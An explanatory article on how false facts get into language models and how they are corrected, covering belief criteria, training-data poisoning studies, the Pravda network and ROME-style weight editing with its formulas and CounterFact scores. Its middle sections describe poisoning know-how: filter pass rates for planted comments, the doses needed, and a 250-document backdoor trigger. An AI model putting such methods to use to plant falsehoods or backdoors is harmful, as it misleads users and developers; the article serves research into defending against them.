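# Correcting False Beliefs in AI Models: Editing, Unlearning and Continued Monitoring

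## What counts as a false belief in a model, and as a lasting correction

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one word at a time, how a passage is likely to continue. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants, which many people now consult for facts, are built on such models. Models learn from vast collections of human writing that contain mistakes, out-of-date statements and some deliberately planted falsehoods, and they pick these up along with what is true. Training a new model to remove one error is slow and expensive, so since about 2020 researchers have looked for ways to correct single facts in a finished model. They still disagree about how deeply these corrections change a model and how long they last.

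### How a model acquires facts

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains the mechanism with the unfinished sentence "New Orleans is in". The program cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of computations called layers, where each token's list takes in information from the tokens before it. The final layer uses the last token's list to give every possible next token a probability. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts again.

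A model's weights are the numbers that govern these computations. A large model has billions of them, and training sets their values. In pretraining, the long first phase, software gives the model the beginning of a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable next time. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of text. For chat assistants, it usually includes a stage in which people rate several answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely.

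This process does not store facts where an engineer could look them up. Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford, described the problem in *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), an interview with the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI. Programmers can fix ordinary software in its source code, but a model's developers do not know which of its billions of weights to change. If they change too little, the model gives the new answer only when the question is worded in one exact way. If they change too much, it names the British prime minister when asked for India's.

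In an invented example, the Varne Bridge opened in 1936, but a popular guidebook gave the year as 1926, and most web pages about the bridge copied the guidebook. After pretraining on those pages, a model might assign a probability of 80 per cent to "1926" and 15 per cent to "1936" as the next word after "The Varne Bridge opened in". That is a good prediction by the standard of pretraining, because 1926 usually followed those words in the training data. The system samples its answers from these probabilities, so it will sometimes give the right year, and a single reply is therefore poor evidence of what the model has learned.

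### What researchers mean by a model's belief

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, conceded that models may not have beliefs in the way people do. They used the word anyway, because it helps to predict behaviour: the philosopher Daniel Dennett had made the same point about raccoons. They preferred it to "knowledge", which on the traditional account means justified true belief and is harder to ascribe to a model. (It also leaves no room for errors.)

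Hase and colleagues' criteria concern consistency. A model that holds a belief should give the same answer when the question is reworded. It should also accept what the belief implies, so a model that believes a viper is a vertebrate should also believe that a viper has a brain. When an engineer changes one belief, the beliefs that depend on it should change too, but unrelated ones, such as whether vipers are venomous, should not. The models tested had around 100 million weights, tiny by present standards, and they did badly. They gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 25.8 per cent on another. The published version of the study, *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023), also concluded that the models' consistency was limited.

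In the 2021 results, different wordings of a question from the first set produced the same answer 92 per cent of the time when the model was right, but only 61 per cent when it was wrong. Many of the wrong answers therefore look more like scattered guesses than settled false beliefs, and correcting a guess does not require displacing a firm rival answer.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model instead. They ask whether some pattern in its internal numbers marks a sentence as true or false and then helps to determine the output. Such a pattern counts as belief-like, on their account, to the degree that it meets four requirements:

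- *Accuracy*: on simple, settled questions, the pattern mostly marks true claims as true.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and rewording, so that "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" get opposite marks.
- *Uniformity*: the same pattern serves for cities, numbers and plants alike.
- *Use*: the output depends on it. If an experimenter flips the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model's advice for a rainy day should get worse.

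No one has shown a pattern that meets all four requirements. One early method read truth from the model's internal numbers with over 80 per cent accuracy on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences. The accuracy requirement also means that a method for reading beliefs must work on true beliefs before anyone can trust it to find false ones.

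More recent evidence makes the word "belief" easier to defend. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. In each field, they asked 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They used one group of answers to estimate a single degree of belief for each case, then used that estimate to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Weak models scored much lower.

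Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs shift within a conversation. When two models reasoned in writing before answering, about half of the variation in the probabilities they stated for a case came from which line of reasoning they happened to produce. A correction that appears in a quick answer may therefore be absent after written reasoning, so a tester has to check both.

### The objection that the word claims too much

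Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply, just as "the Shire" is a good reply to a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring. The first reply is about the real world and the second is about a novel, but the bare model does the same thing in both cases and cannot check either reply against anything outside text. An encyclopedia also contains knowledge, and nobody thinks it believes anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the comparison with tracks in the snow, which carry information about the local wildlife even though the snow knows nothing about it.

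Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with how a model reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many domains. A model might likewise come to represent truth because doing so improves its predictions. Shanahan (2024) later clarified in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that he objected to careless use of words. He allowed that less caution is needed as systems gain cameras, web access and other ways of finding things out.

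Two practical worries remain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is easy to get a model to assert one thing and then its opposite. If the model only produces text, it takes no action that would show which assertion to treat as its belief. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) discusses the view that a model trained on text from millions of authors simulates many speakers and has no single set of beliefs. If so, an edit might correct a false belief in one simulated speaker but not in another.

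Correcting a model does not require settling whether models really have beliefs. For the purpose of repair, a false belief is a false claim that a model asserts or relies on across many differently worded questions and tasks. This definition does not depend on whether models are conscious, and Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. A one-off slip does not count, so a model that answers "1926" once in twenty tries and "1936" otherwise has no false belief about the bridge.

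### Three kinds of falsehood

Some claims, such as the one about the bridge, were false when the model learned them. The bridge is the easiest case in one respect, because the correct year will always be 1936. But the copied web pages will also remain available for the next round of training.

Other claims were once true but are now out of date. Training text is fixed when it is collected, so, as *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) notes, models inevitably encode some outdated knowledge. In February 2023, Stanford HAI gave the example of ChatGPT, which had not been updated to reflect that Rishi Sunak had become British prime minister. Sunak left office in July 2024, so a correction made then would have been out of date within a year and a half. Deleting the old text would not help, because it was right when it was written and is still useful for answering questions about the past. Facts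 of this kind need dates and regular updates.

Other false claims are planted deliberately, for instance through data poisoning, which means placing false text where a developer will collect it for training. A planted claim can become deeply embedded. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on tens of thousands of generated documents that treated a chosen falsehood as fact, such as that cakes are normally baked at 450°F. The model then used the falsehood in recipes and computer code, and plausible claims like this one mostly withstood a four-turn debate with a second model that argued against them. Anyone repairing deliberate damage faces an opponent who may have planted other claims that haven't been found, and who can plant more later. A tool that corrects a belief can also install a bad one, and Hase and colleagues saw no clear way to separate these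 two uses of their own methods.

### Four tests of a lasting correction

Suppose an engineer has changed the model so that it completes "The Varne Bridge opened in" with "1936". Whether the correction lasts depends on what happens to the model afterwards, and four different things can happen.

*Rewording and consequences.* Users will ask when the bridge was finished, how old it is, or whether it is older than the Sydney Harbour Bridge, which opened in 1932. Somebody will ask for help planning its centenary. A corrected model puts the centenary in 2036 and says that Sydney's bridge is older. Its answers about when other bridges opened don't change. A model that answers "1936" but still suggests celebrating the centenary in 2026 has only learned to repeat the corrected date.

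*Later training.* Developers keep fine-tuning their models, for example to improve coding or politeness, and every round changes weights that may carry the correction. The model may start giving the old year for the Varne Bridge again, even though none of the new training text mentions the bridge. The accounts of belief above give little guidance here because they describe a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be stable over time but left the question open, and they hesitated to require stability while a model's weights are changing.

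People may deliberately try to reverse a correction. A user may insist on 1926 and paste in a page of the guidebook, and somebody with access to the weights can train the old answer back in. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* notes that models already reject some false claims from users and accept others. It also points out that developers have conflicting aims, because they want a model to accept any correction from them but resist false ones from untrustworthy people, and that the usual tests do not record who is asking for the change. The stakes are low for a bridge but higher when the corrected claim concerns a medicine or an election.

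A lasting correction has to survive *repetition of the falsehood*. The guidebook goes into a new edition, more websites copy it, and the next collection of training text contains 1926 a few thousand more times. This pressure comes from text about the bridge itself, and it can arise without anyone intending harm. To pass this test, the model has to give the town archive more weight than the copies. It must still consider new evidence, because the archive might one day show that 1926 was right. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* cites some evidence that models learn during fine-tuning to rely more on informative sources, and also evidence that they often judge trustworthiness by poor signs when they answer from documents.

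Published results need some care, because most experiments change a fact the model has right to something false, which is the reverse of correcting a false belief. Hase and colleagues compared this kind of test with the real task. Edits succeeded 97.4 per cent of the time when the target was a plausible alternative from the model's own list of candidate answers, and 94.5 per cent of the time when it was the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong. The gap is small, but it suggests that the usual test overstates how well the methods work.

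### When nobody can say what the corrected model should answer

The test of consequences requires someone to know what the consequences are. The bridge's age is simple subtraction. But the model may also have learned that Mayor Brandt, who held office from 1922 to 1930, cut the ribbon, and that the ferry stopped running on opening day. Correcting the year to 1936 doesn't determine whether another mayor cut the ribbon or Brandt came back as a guest. It also doesn't determine whether the ferry ran for ten more years or stopped in 1926 and left the town without a crossing.

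*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* treats the difficulty as an old philosophical problem, belief revision, which concerns how a rational agent should absorb new information. Under the classical theory, when a new fact contradicts old beliefs, the agent should give up those with the least explanatory power, but philosophers have never agreed on how to pick them. If a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both something else. Corrections that only deny a claim are the most ambiguous, as when "The bridge did not open in 1926" leaves every other year possible.

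Background beliefs make it even harder to judge a model's conclusions, as the raven paradox shows. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so seeing a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects one believes remain unseen. The apple proves the claim if it is the last unseen object in the world and every raven so far was black, but it adds almost nothing if billions of objects remain. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. In the bridge case, whether the model should give up its belief about the mayor or its belief about the ferry likewise depends on what else it believes and how firmly. The critique, which appeared in 2024, surveyed the field and found no editing study that checked a model's background beliefs before judging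 its conclusions.

Confidence is a further problem because a model can express it in two ways. It can give the answer "1936" a probability of 80 per cent, or it can give a probability of 100 per cent to a statement that it is 80 per cent sure of that answer. Editing one may not change the other, and researchers do not know which better reflects what the model has learned.

To get a case with a definite right answer, the team behind the critique built a small artificial world. They generated a text of 204 million tokens in which some facts make others likely (a person's school, for example, affects that person's probable occupation) and trained a model of 83 million weights on it. A separate statistical model, fitted to the same text, calculated what a rational agent should conclude after any edit, by adding up over all the schools a person might have attended:

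P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

An edit that changes the school changes the last factor, and so changes the expected occupation. The team made these edits with a light form of fine-tuning. The edited model reproduced the requested fact every time, but when the edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model gave the right new answer in only 1 per cent of cases. This result comes from a very small model and a single editing method, and the team allowed that a larger model might do better. What counts as the right answer also depends on their choice of statistical model.

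The problem is milder when an edit corrects a false belief than when it inserts an invented one. No one could say what the Apollo astronauts would have brought home if the moon were made of cheese, but the Varne ferry stopped on a particular date, even if the engineer doesn't know it. The edit still leaves out such related facts. Slocum and colleagues supplied them by generating training documents from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including its background and implications. For the bridge, the description would give the start of construction, the mayor in 1936 and the ferry's last day. Someone would have to research these details for every fact that needs correcting before writing the description.

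## How false information enters a model and stays there

A wrong date for the Varne Bridge can enter a model's training data without anyone planting it. A visitor repeats that date, 1926, from the guidebook in a comment under a travel article, and the comment becomes possible training data like any other text on the public web. Most such text never reaches a model, because developers collect and filter their data in several stages, but the usual filters don't check whether a sentence is true.

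### From a web page to the training set

Developers usually start from a crawl, which is a collection of web pages copied by a program that follows links. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes large crawls that anyone can use. Other software extracts the readable text from each page and removes pages that look like spam, are in the wrong language or seem poorly written.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a reader's comment gets through these stages. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of them. To avoid posting on live sites, they swapped existing comments in the crawled copies for short texts of their own. They then ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the comments, and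 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed every filter. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training set is the product of the three figures:

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about 13 pages in 10,000. Wikipedia makes up less of Dolma 3, about 7 documents in 10,000. But the estimate assumes a campaign that reaches every page with a comment section. The test comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, so their share of the words would be far lower than their share of the pages. Commercial developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

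Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, which is not much better. The filters measure features such as length, repetition and style, so a false sentence in good English scores as well as a true one. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite training text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues found that this step removed gibberish but kept the meaning of about two-thirds of the planted claims.

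### How repetition builds a fact, and how it fades

One page normally has little effect on what a model ends up asserting. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured the effect of each exposure to a fact. They resumed pretraining from publicly released, partly trained versions of the open model OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They mixed in short passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, so the facts would be new to the model. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, either word for word or in paraphrase, at intervals of 100 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of text). The team then tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct ending of test sentences.

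The probability jumped after each exposure and then sank as training continued on other text. Further exposures added to whatever was left. To describe the sinking, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the total gain remained t steps after its peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of the correct ending. R is 1 at the peak, shortly after the last exposure, and 0 when the model is back where it started. The losses roughly followed a simple rule:

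R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The constant a gives the speed of forgetting. Under this rule, a model loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so forgetting is fast at first and then slows. Passages repeated word for word produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but those gains generally faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two had reached similar levels.

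A model therefore learns a fact only if the training text repeats it before the gain from the previous mention has faded. Chang and colleagues use "learnability threshold" for the longest gap between mentions that still lets the model learn the fact. This favors common errors over rarely stated truths. If thousands of pages date the Varne Bridge to 1926 and only the town archive gives 1936, the gains for the false date add up while those for the true date keep fading. Developers routinely delete duplicate pages, which removes direct copies of the guidebook but leaves pages that repeat its date in different wording.

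Larger models also have this problem. The 7-billion-weight model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, and the mechanism works the same way whether or not the passage is true. However, the experiment did not test falsehoods that are contradicted by other text, as real ones are. Nothing else in the training data contradicted the invented facts about Mars, whereas 1926 and 1936 are alternative ways to complete the same sentence.

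### Where the weights hold a fact

Each layer of a model has two main parts. The first, attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The second, the feed-forward part, processes each token's list of numbers separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues argued in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021) that this second part works as an associative memory, which means that it finds things by resemblance and has no addresses to look up. One set of its weights holds thousands of patterns, or keys. Another set holds a list of numbers, or value, to go with each key. In simplified form, the layer computes

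output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the token's list, x · kᵢ measures how well it matches key number i, and f reduces poor matches to about zero. The layer adds up the values of the keys that match, and the model adds this sum to the token's list before passing it on.

When the model processes the words "Varne Bridge", one key might match bridges in general, another the town, and a third public works of the 1920s. Their values together push the model towards "1926". Later layers also contribute, and attention carries the result to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. No single weight contains the date, and the weights that produce it also help to produce other facts, so erasing them would damage answers about other bridges too.

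A fact can still depend on a fairly small part of the model. According to *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, altering 1.1 per cent of a model's weights was enough to insert false biomedical facts, while performance on other biomedical tasks held up. The experiment covered 1,025 such facts. It shows that a narrow change can override a fact, but not that the fact was stored only in the altered weights.

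In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained models on false statements until the answers changed. As each altered model processed a question, they replaced its internal numbers at one layer, or at three neighbouring layers, with those of the original model. This restored the correct preference in at most 56.8 per cent of cases, and it helped less where the false preference was stronger. The replacements worked best in the upper layers, such as layers 29 to 36 of the model with 3 billion weights. These layers are close to the output, so they may be where the model forms the false answer rather than where it stores it.

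### How much false text it takes

Further training can replace a model's correct answers with false ones, and how often this happens depends heavily on the share of false statements in the training text. Churina and colleagues continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on text about 52 well-known facts. When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models favoured the false answer in 5 to 9 per cent of cases. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the statements were false, and to more than 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were. (The study's abstract gives the last figure for the whole range from 50 to 100 per cent, but its results do not support this.) The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so false answers had mostly replaced true ones. Individual answers tended to flip suddenly after a long period of stability.

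These conditions were extreme because the training text contained only statements of the test facts. The most heavily trained models also began to produce repetitive or fragmented text when asked to justify their answers, so part of the effect may come from general damage to the models.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, came closer to ordinary conditions by training models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 7 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was planted text. Some of the planted text made false comparisons, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. Even after being fine-tuned into chat assistants, the models favoured the planted answers more often than models trained without the planted text, including on wordings that had not appeared in training. One model with 7 billion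 weights replied that Texas was slightly smaller than California and invented areas for both, though Texas is much larger. The question contained no special phrase, so any user could have received this answer.

Graf and colleagues also trained models from scratch, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, and planted preferences between competing brands, such as Citroën over Renault. In their tests, later fine-tuning removed most of the effect. With planted text at 0.1 per cent of tokens, the largest pretrained model favoured the planted brand in 71.5 per cent of tests, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Fine-tuning on instructions reduced that gap from 19 points to 2.6. In the smallest model, the gap fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a question and answer, the largest model showed no effect after fine-tuning.

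The two studies reached different results on how much survives, and they differ in too many ways to show why. They used different training sets and tuning data, and brand preferences may be easier to suppress than claims about rivers. Neither tested whether further training could bring back a preference that tuning had suppressed.

Much smaller amounts of false data have had measurable effects in medical models. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 per cent of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training set, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the study's finding that 2,000 articles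 of vaccine misinformation, about one million tokens out of 100 billion, increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. That increase matters if many patients use the model, but it is far from making the model assert a particular falsehood however the question is worded.

The best-known result in this field comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, rather than state false facts. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, though they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker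 would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, and therefore add far more text for a larger model.

Anthropic's experiment does not show that 250 web pages can convince any model that the Varne Bridge opened in 1926. A made-up trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so hardly any other text teaches the model a different response to it. A false fact has to compete with every page that states the true one, and the results of Churina and colleagues suggest that the proportion of false pages then matters. Anthropic called the planted behaviour low-stakes and said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) also found, in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, that factual answers can be changed without a trigger, but no one has shown that a fixed number of documents is enough to change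 a model's answer about a well-documented fact.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether training on clean text removes a planted behaviour. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger slowly came to work less often, at a rate that varied with how the planted documents had been spread through the earlier training.

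### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which has no connection with the newspaper, is a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, described it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year.

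The American Sunlight Project suggested in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the intended readers of the network's sites might be machines. The sites are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, so they are poorly suited to persuading people directly, but crawlers copy pages whether or not anybody visits them. The group called the suspected strategy "LLM grooming". It also considered other explanations, including a simple wish to flood the web with the same stories.

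The network publishes enough articles to make the idea worth taking seriously. If each article had 300 words, the network would publish about a billion words a year. In a training set of a trillion tokens, that would be close to the 0.1 per cent dose that Zhang and colleagues used. But the dose for any one claim would be much lower, because the articles cover many subjects, many duplicate one another, and filters would remove some of them.

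*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so a search turns up whatever else exists. The paper's audit of four chatbots found that they rarely referred to Pravda sites, and did so mainly when answering narrow questions that established news outlets had barely covered. On this view, chatbots repeat the network's claims because nothing better is available, which can happen without anyone manipulating them.

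Grooming is a claim about what the publishers intend, and chatbot answers can't settle it, because a campaign might succeed or fail whether or not it was deliberate. The data-void account explains when false claims reach chatbot answers, and it has better support on that question. It also fits the training experiments, in which planted claims are most effective when few true statements compete with them. For the same reason, Graf and colleagues expect languages with less text online to be easier targets.

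Many chatbots use retrieval, fetching web pages while they answer, so an answer that links to a Pravda page may repeat a falsehood that isn't in the model's weights. To find out whether the claim is in the weights, a tester has to switch retrieval off and ask again. This matters for repair because blocking a website immediately stops retrieval from it but doesn't change what the model has already learned.

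### Why the supply does not stop

Correcting a model does not change the web. When the developer trains a successor from scratch, its weights start as random numbers, so edits to the old model do not carry over. The new training set will probably contain the guidebook's date. If the old model gave users the 1926 date before it was corrected, the set may also contain any of those answers that users posted online.

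Developers also update models by continuing their pretraining on newly collected text. Churina and colleagues point out that such text inevitably mixes verified facts with speculation, error and coordinated misinformation. An update meant to add recent news can therefore strengthen a mistake already in the model.

Fixing the source helps only with later copies. If the travel site corrects its article the day after a crawler's visit, the crawl still contains the error, and developers may keep using that crawl for years. Wikipedia has the same weakness because it regularly publishes complete copies of itself for download. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that malicious edits could alter 6.5 per cent of the English edition in such a copy. Those edits would remain in the copy even if volunteers soon undid them on the live site.

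The fading that Chang and colleagues measured also affects corrections. A single page from the town archive giving 1936 would slightly raise the probability of the correct year, but training on other text would then undo most of that gain. For 1936 to become about as probable as 1926, it would have to appear about as often and in as many different wordings in each new model's training data.

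## How editing methods rewrite a single stored fact

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained model and tries to leave the rest alone. Many editing methods are called locate-then-edit methods because they find the layers where a model recalls a fact, then calculate a change to the weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first of these methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Researchers have since changed the formula several times but kept the same account of how a layer stores facts.

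Editing methods treat a fact as a subject (the Varne Bridge), a relation (opened in) and an object (1926). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object.

### Finding where the model recalls a fact

ROME chooses its layer by causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same unfinished sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the software records the list of numbers for every token at every layer. In the second, it adds random noise to the lists for "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer, and the model usually stops predicting "Seattle". The third run repeats the noise but puts back one of the recorded lists. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that list carried information the answer needed. The size of the recovery is called the indirect effect:

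indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one list restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single list of numbers at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name. On this account, the model retrieves facts about the Varne Bridge while it processes the word "Bridge", before it reaches "opened in".

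### ROME's formula

ROME also treats the feed-forward part as an associative memory, but it changes only the second set of weights. These weights form a matrix W, a rectangular table of numbers, which turns one list of numbers, the key k, into another, the value v, so v = Wk. In ROME, a key represents a whole subject, and the value holds the information the layer retrieves about it.

To edit the bridge's date, the software first computes the bridge's key, k\*. It runs the model on about 50 short texts that end with "the Varne Bridge" and averages the lists that reach W at the last token. Averaging keeps the edit from depending on the words before the name.

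Next, it searches for a new value, v\*, without changing any weights yet. It replaces the layer's output with a list of numbers and adjusts that list step by step until the model completes "The Varne Bridge opened in" with "1936". The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "The Varne Bridge is a", so that the model still treats it as a bridge.

Finally, the software calculates a new matrix W′ that sends k\* exactly to v\* and otherwise disturbs the outputs for existing keys as little as possible, measured by total squared error. The solution is

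W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W is the old matrix and W′ the new one.
- k\* is the subject's key and v\* is the value that produces the new answer.
- C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of the facts already stored. C records which directions those keys tend to point in. Nobody has a list of the stored keys, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.
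- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, the matrix that undoes multiplication by C.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row (or, for a matrix, swaps rows and columns).
- Λ is the gap between the wanted output and the current one, divided by a single number that gives the correction the right size.

The update is a column multiplied by a row, which gives a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single column. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify the edited layer of a model, which could help expose a planted falsehood.

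### Where side effects come from

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what the formula does. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged. Let the bridge's key be k\* = (1, 0) and the value for the new date be v\* = (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the new matrix is

W′ = [1 0; 0 1] + [−1 0; 1 0] = [0 0; 1 1]

with a semicolon between rows. It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. A fact with the key (0, 1) has nothing in common with the bridge's key, and its output is still (0, 1). But a fact with the key (0.8, 0.6) overlaps with the bridge, and its output moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). In general, the output for any key k changes by

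(v\* − Wk\*) × ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The fraction on the right measures how much k overlaps with k\*. It is 1 for the bridge, 0 for the unrelated fact and 0.8 for the overlapping fact, which therefore receives 80 per cent of the correction meant for the bridge.

C makes the formula change the outputs for common keys less and those for rare keys more. Suppose the layer holds eleven facts: one with the key (1, 0), one with (0, 1) and nine with (0.8, 0.6). With C calculated from these keys, the output for (0.8, 0.6) moves only to about (0.61, 0.79). The output for (0, 1), which did not change without C, now changes almost completely, to about (1.02, −0.02). The total error is still smaller than without C.

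A real layer has far more room for keys to stay apart. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, measured the overlap between keys in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a scale where 1 means two keys point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Keys for different subjects scored about 0.04, and keys for differently worded prompts about the same fact scored between 0.88 and 0.92. They argue that C is therefore unnecessary for protecting other subjects. It can also do harm, because C⁻¹ magnifies small differences between wordings, so an edit may work for a statement and fail for a question. Their evidence comes from editing several facts about one subject together, which is harder than a single edit.

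That harder case is common. The key depends on the subject and not on the relation, so the bridge's opening date and its architect have nearly the same key, and one value has to encode both answers.

### How researchers score an edit

Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, which became a standard dataset for testing edits. Each of its 21,919 records asks for a change from a true statement to a false one, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The false answers start out unlikely, so a method can't succeed by nudging a model towards something it already half accepts. Three measures use the dataset:

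- *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, on the sentence used for the edit.
- *Paraphrase success* applies the same test to rewordings of that sentence.
- *Neighbourhood success* looks at similar subjects for which the old answer is true and should stay. It is the share of prompts about them on which the old answer is still more probable than the new one.

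For the Varne Bridge, the neighbours would be bridges that really opened in 1926. A combined score takes the harmonic mean of the three measures, which is low if any of them is low. Two further measures check whether the model's longer text is repetitive and whether it fits the new fact.

The table shows the results, as percentages, of single edits to GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records. Constrained fine-tuning limits how much any weight can change, and MEND is a learned editor from 2021.

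| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase success | Neighbourhood success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every method could make the model repeat the new statement. Ordinary fine-tuning also made the model give the new answer for neighbouring subjects, and constrained fine-tuning often failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME largely avoided both problems.

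These measures are lenient. An edit counts as effective if the model gives the new answer, "1936", a probability of 3 per cent and the old answer, "1926", 2 per cent, even if its most probable answer is "1941". With ROME, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited sentence but 62.7 on rewordings, while the success rate fell only from 100 to 96.4 per cent. None of the three measures tests consequences of the edit, such as the date of the bridge's centenary.

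The other common dataset, zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with real answers, so using it is closer to correcting a false belief. It is also stricter, because the right answer has to be the model's top choice. But it tests for damage with an unrelated question picked at random, which seldom reveals any. In the ROME experiments, the unedited model and all the editing methods scored between 23 and 25 per cent on those questions.

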